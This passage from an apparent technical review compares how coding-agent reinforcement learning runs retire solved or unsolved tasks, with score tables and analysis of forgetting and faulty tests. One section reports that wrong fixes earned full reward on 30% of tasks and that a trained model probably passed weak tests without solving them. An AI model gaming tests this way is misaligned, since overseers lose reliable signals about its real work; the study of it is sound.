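| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The scores at step 350 show that most tasks were not retired by luck. A task with a true pass rate of 0.8 has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row, so a rule based on one group can retire tasks that the model has only partly learned. If this had happened often, the average score would have been well below 0.95.

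By step 500, the smaller model had lost 10 to 12 points on all three sources, while the larger one had barely changed. Some of the loss came from badly formatted or cut-off output, which received a reward of −1. On R2E-Gym, these failures rose from 3 to 28 of 1,200 rollouts. If all 25 additional failures would otherwise have been successes, they account for about four of the ten points lost there.

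Training rewards gave little warning of the decline. Because retirement leaves harder tasks behind, the average reward on the remaining tasks falls even if the model is improving. Liu and colleagues correct for this by counting every retired task as solved:

adjusted reward = [*m* + (*D* − *m*) × average reward on remaining tasks] / *D*

where *D* is the original number of tasks and *m* the number retired. Between steps 250 and 450, the average on the remaining tasks fell from 0.437 to 0.258, but the adjusted reward fell only from 0.636 to 0.614. The correction assumes that the model never forgets a retired task, so it can't reveal forgetting. A developer who retires tasks needs to retest some of them.

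Retirement alone doesn't explain the forgetting. By step 350, training had retired 44% of the smaller model's tasks and 41% of the larger one's, and most of the retired tasks were the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep old skills while learning the remaining tasks. It may also have become worse at coding in general, since its score on unfamiliar bugs fell by a similar amount. Training the smaller model again without retiring solved tasks would help to separate these explanations.

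### When faulty tests decide what is easy

The same study shows that a sampler can treat a badly tested task as easy. Liu and colleagues used a language model to write and run trial solutions for 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual validation. A plausible but wrong fix earned the full reward on 5,351 of them (30%). Other tests rejected correct fixes that differed from the original, so some tasks were hard only because of their tests.

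They then trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with stricter tests. By step 250, the retirement rule had removed 40.9% of the first copy's tasks but only 29.0% of the second's. The copy with stricter tests did better on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 59.1% at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. The first copy had probably passed the original tests on some tasks without solving them, and the rule removed those tasks anyway.

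A bias toward hard tasks, by contrast, favours tasks with overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions, just as it favours mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. In another comparison, Liu and colleagues trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed their additional checks and on 7,500 that had failed them. By step 250, the model had retired 35.3% of the tasks that passed and 23.8% of those that failed.

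### Practices side by side

| Run | Measure of difficulty | Solved tasks | Unsolved tasks | Test of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Turns and thinking tokens | No prompt returns after use | No prompt returns after use | None alongside the rule |
| MiMo | Pass rate, before and during training | Stay in a pool that supplies 10% of draws | Leave before training if stronger models fail; partial credit for code | Preliminary comparison without published scores |
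| BlueLM-GUI | Current model's pass rate after each round | Leave the reinforcement learning pool | Leave the pool; repaired rollouts serve for imitation | No ablation devoted to retirement |
| OriGent | Another model's successes in up to four attempts | Leave before training if solved more than twice | Stay if a stronger model solves them | None |
| Arctic-SWE, first run | Current model's results in groups of eight | Leave after one all-success group | Leave after three all-failure groups in a row | Yes, for unsolved tasks only |
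| Arctic-SWE, second run | Current model's results in groups of eight | Leave after one all-success group | Stay | Retest of retired tasks, but no run that kept them |

Developers differ more in how they treat solved tasks than in how they treat zero-variance groups. The teams behind MiMo, OriGent and Arctic-SWE all filter zero-variance groups out of the update, and vivo discards groups with success rates outside a useful range. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent discoveries would be, because developers copy each other's methods. For example, Xiaomi's team and Cui and colleagues both cite DAPO as the source of their filter.

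The final scores cannot show how much a sampling rule contributed. The OriGent agent's score on hardware repairs rose 33.4 points, from 40.8% to 74.2%, but 26.0 of those points came from imitation before reinforcement learning began. The other 7.4 came during reinforcement learning, when the agent also learned to work for much longer, with average turns per task rising from 125 to 222. Cui and colleagues did not train a second agent on unscreened tasks for comparison. Doing so would have been expensive, since reinforcement learning alone took 369 hours on 64 high-end GPUs.

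The cause of instability is equally hard to identify. Before their large runs, Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 160 tasks that the model could already sometimes solve. With two public training recipes, reward rose to about 70% and then training became unstable, although no tasks had been removed. Stricter format checks and closer agreement between the rollout and training software fixed most of the problem, and the final recipe reached a reward above 95%. A developer who saw a similar collapse after removing solved tasks could easily blame the removal when the cause was something else.

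Liu and colleagues compare their first Arctic-SWE run with FrogNano, a coding agent trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model. FrogNano's developers repeatedly generated new tasks, first aiming for a pass rate of about 50% and later for harder tasks. FrogNano scored 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified after 256,000 rollouts, while the Arctic-SWE run reached 62.0% with a fixed starting pool of tasks and about 44,000 rollouts. This suggests that developers can reach that score without constantly adjusting task difficulty. But the comparison wasn't controlled. The two projects also used different tools, update rules and ways of shaping the reward, so the results don't show that the adjustment was useless.

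Published reports are also selective. A team that tries a bias toward hard tasks and sees no benefit will probably drop it and describe only the final recipe. *MiMo* is unusual in mentioning a sampling choice that failed, but it gives this only one sentence.
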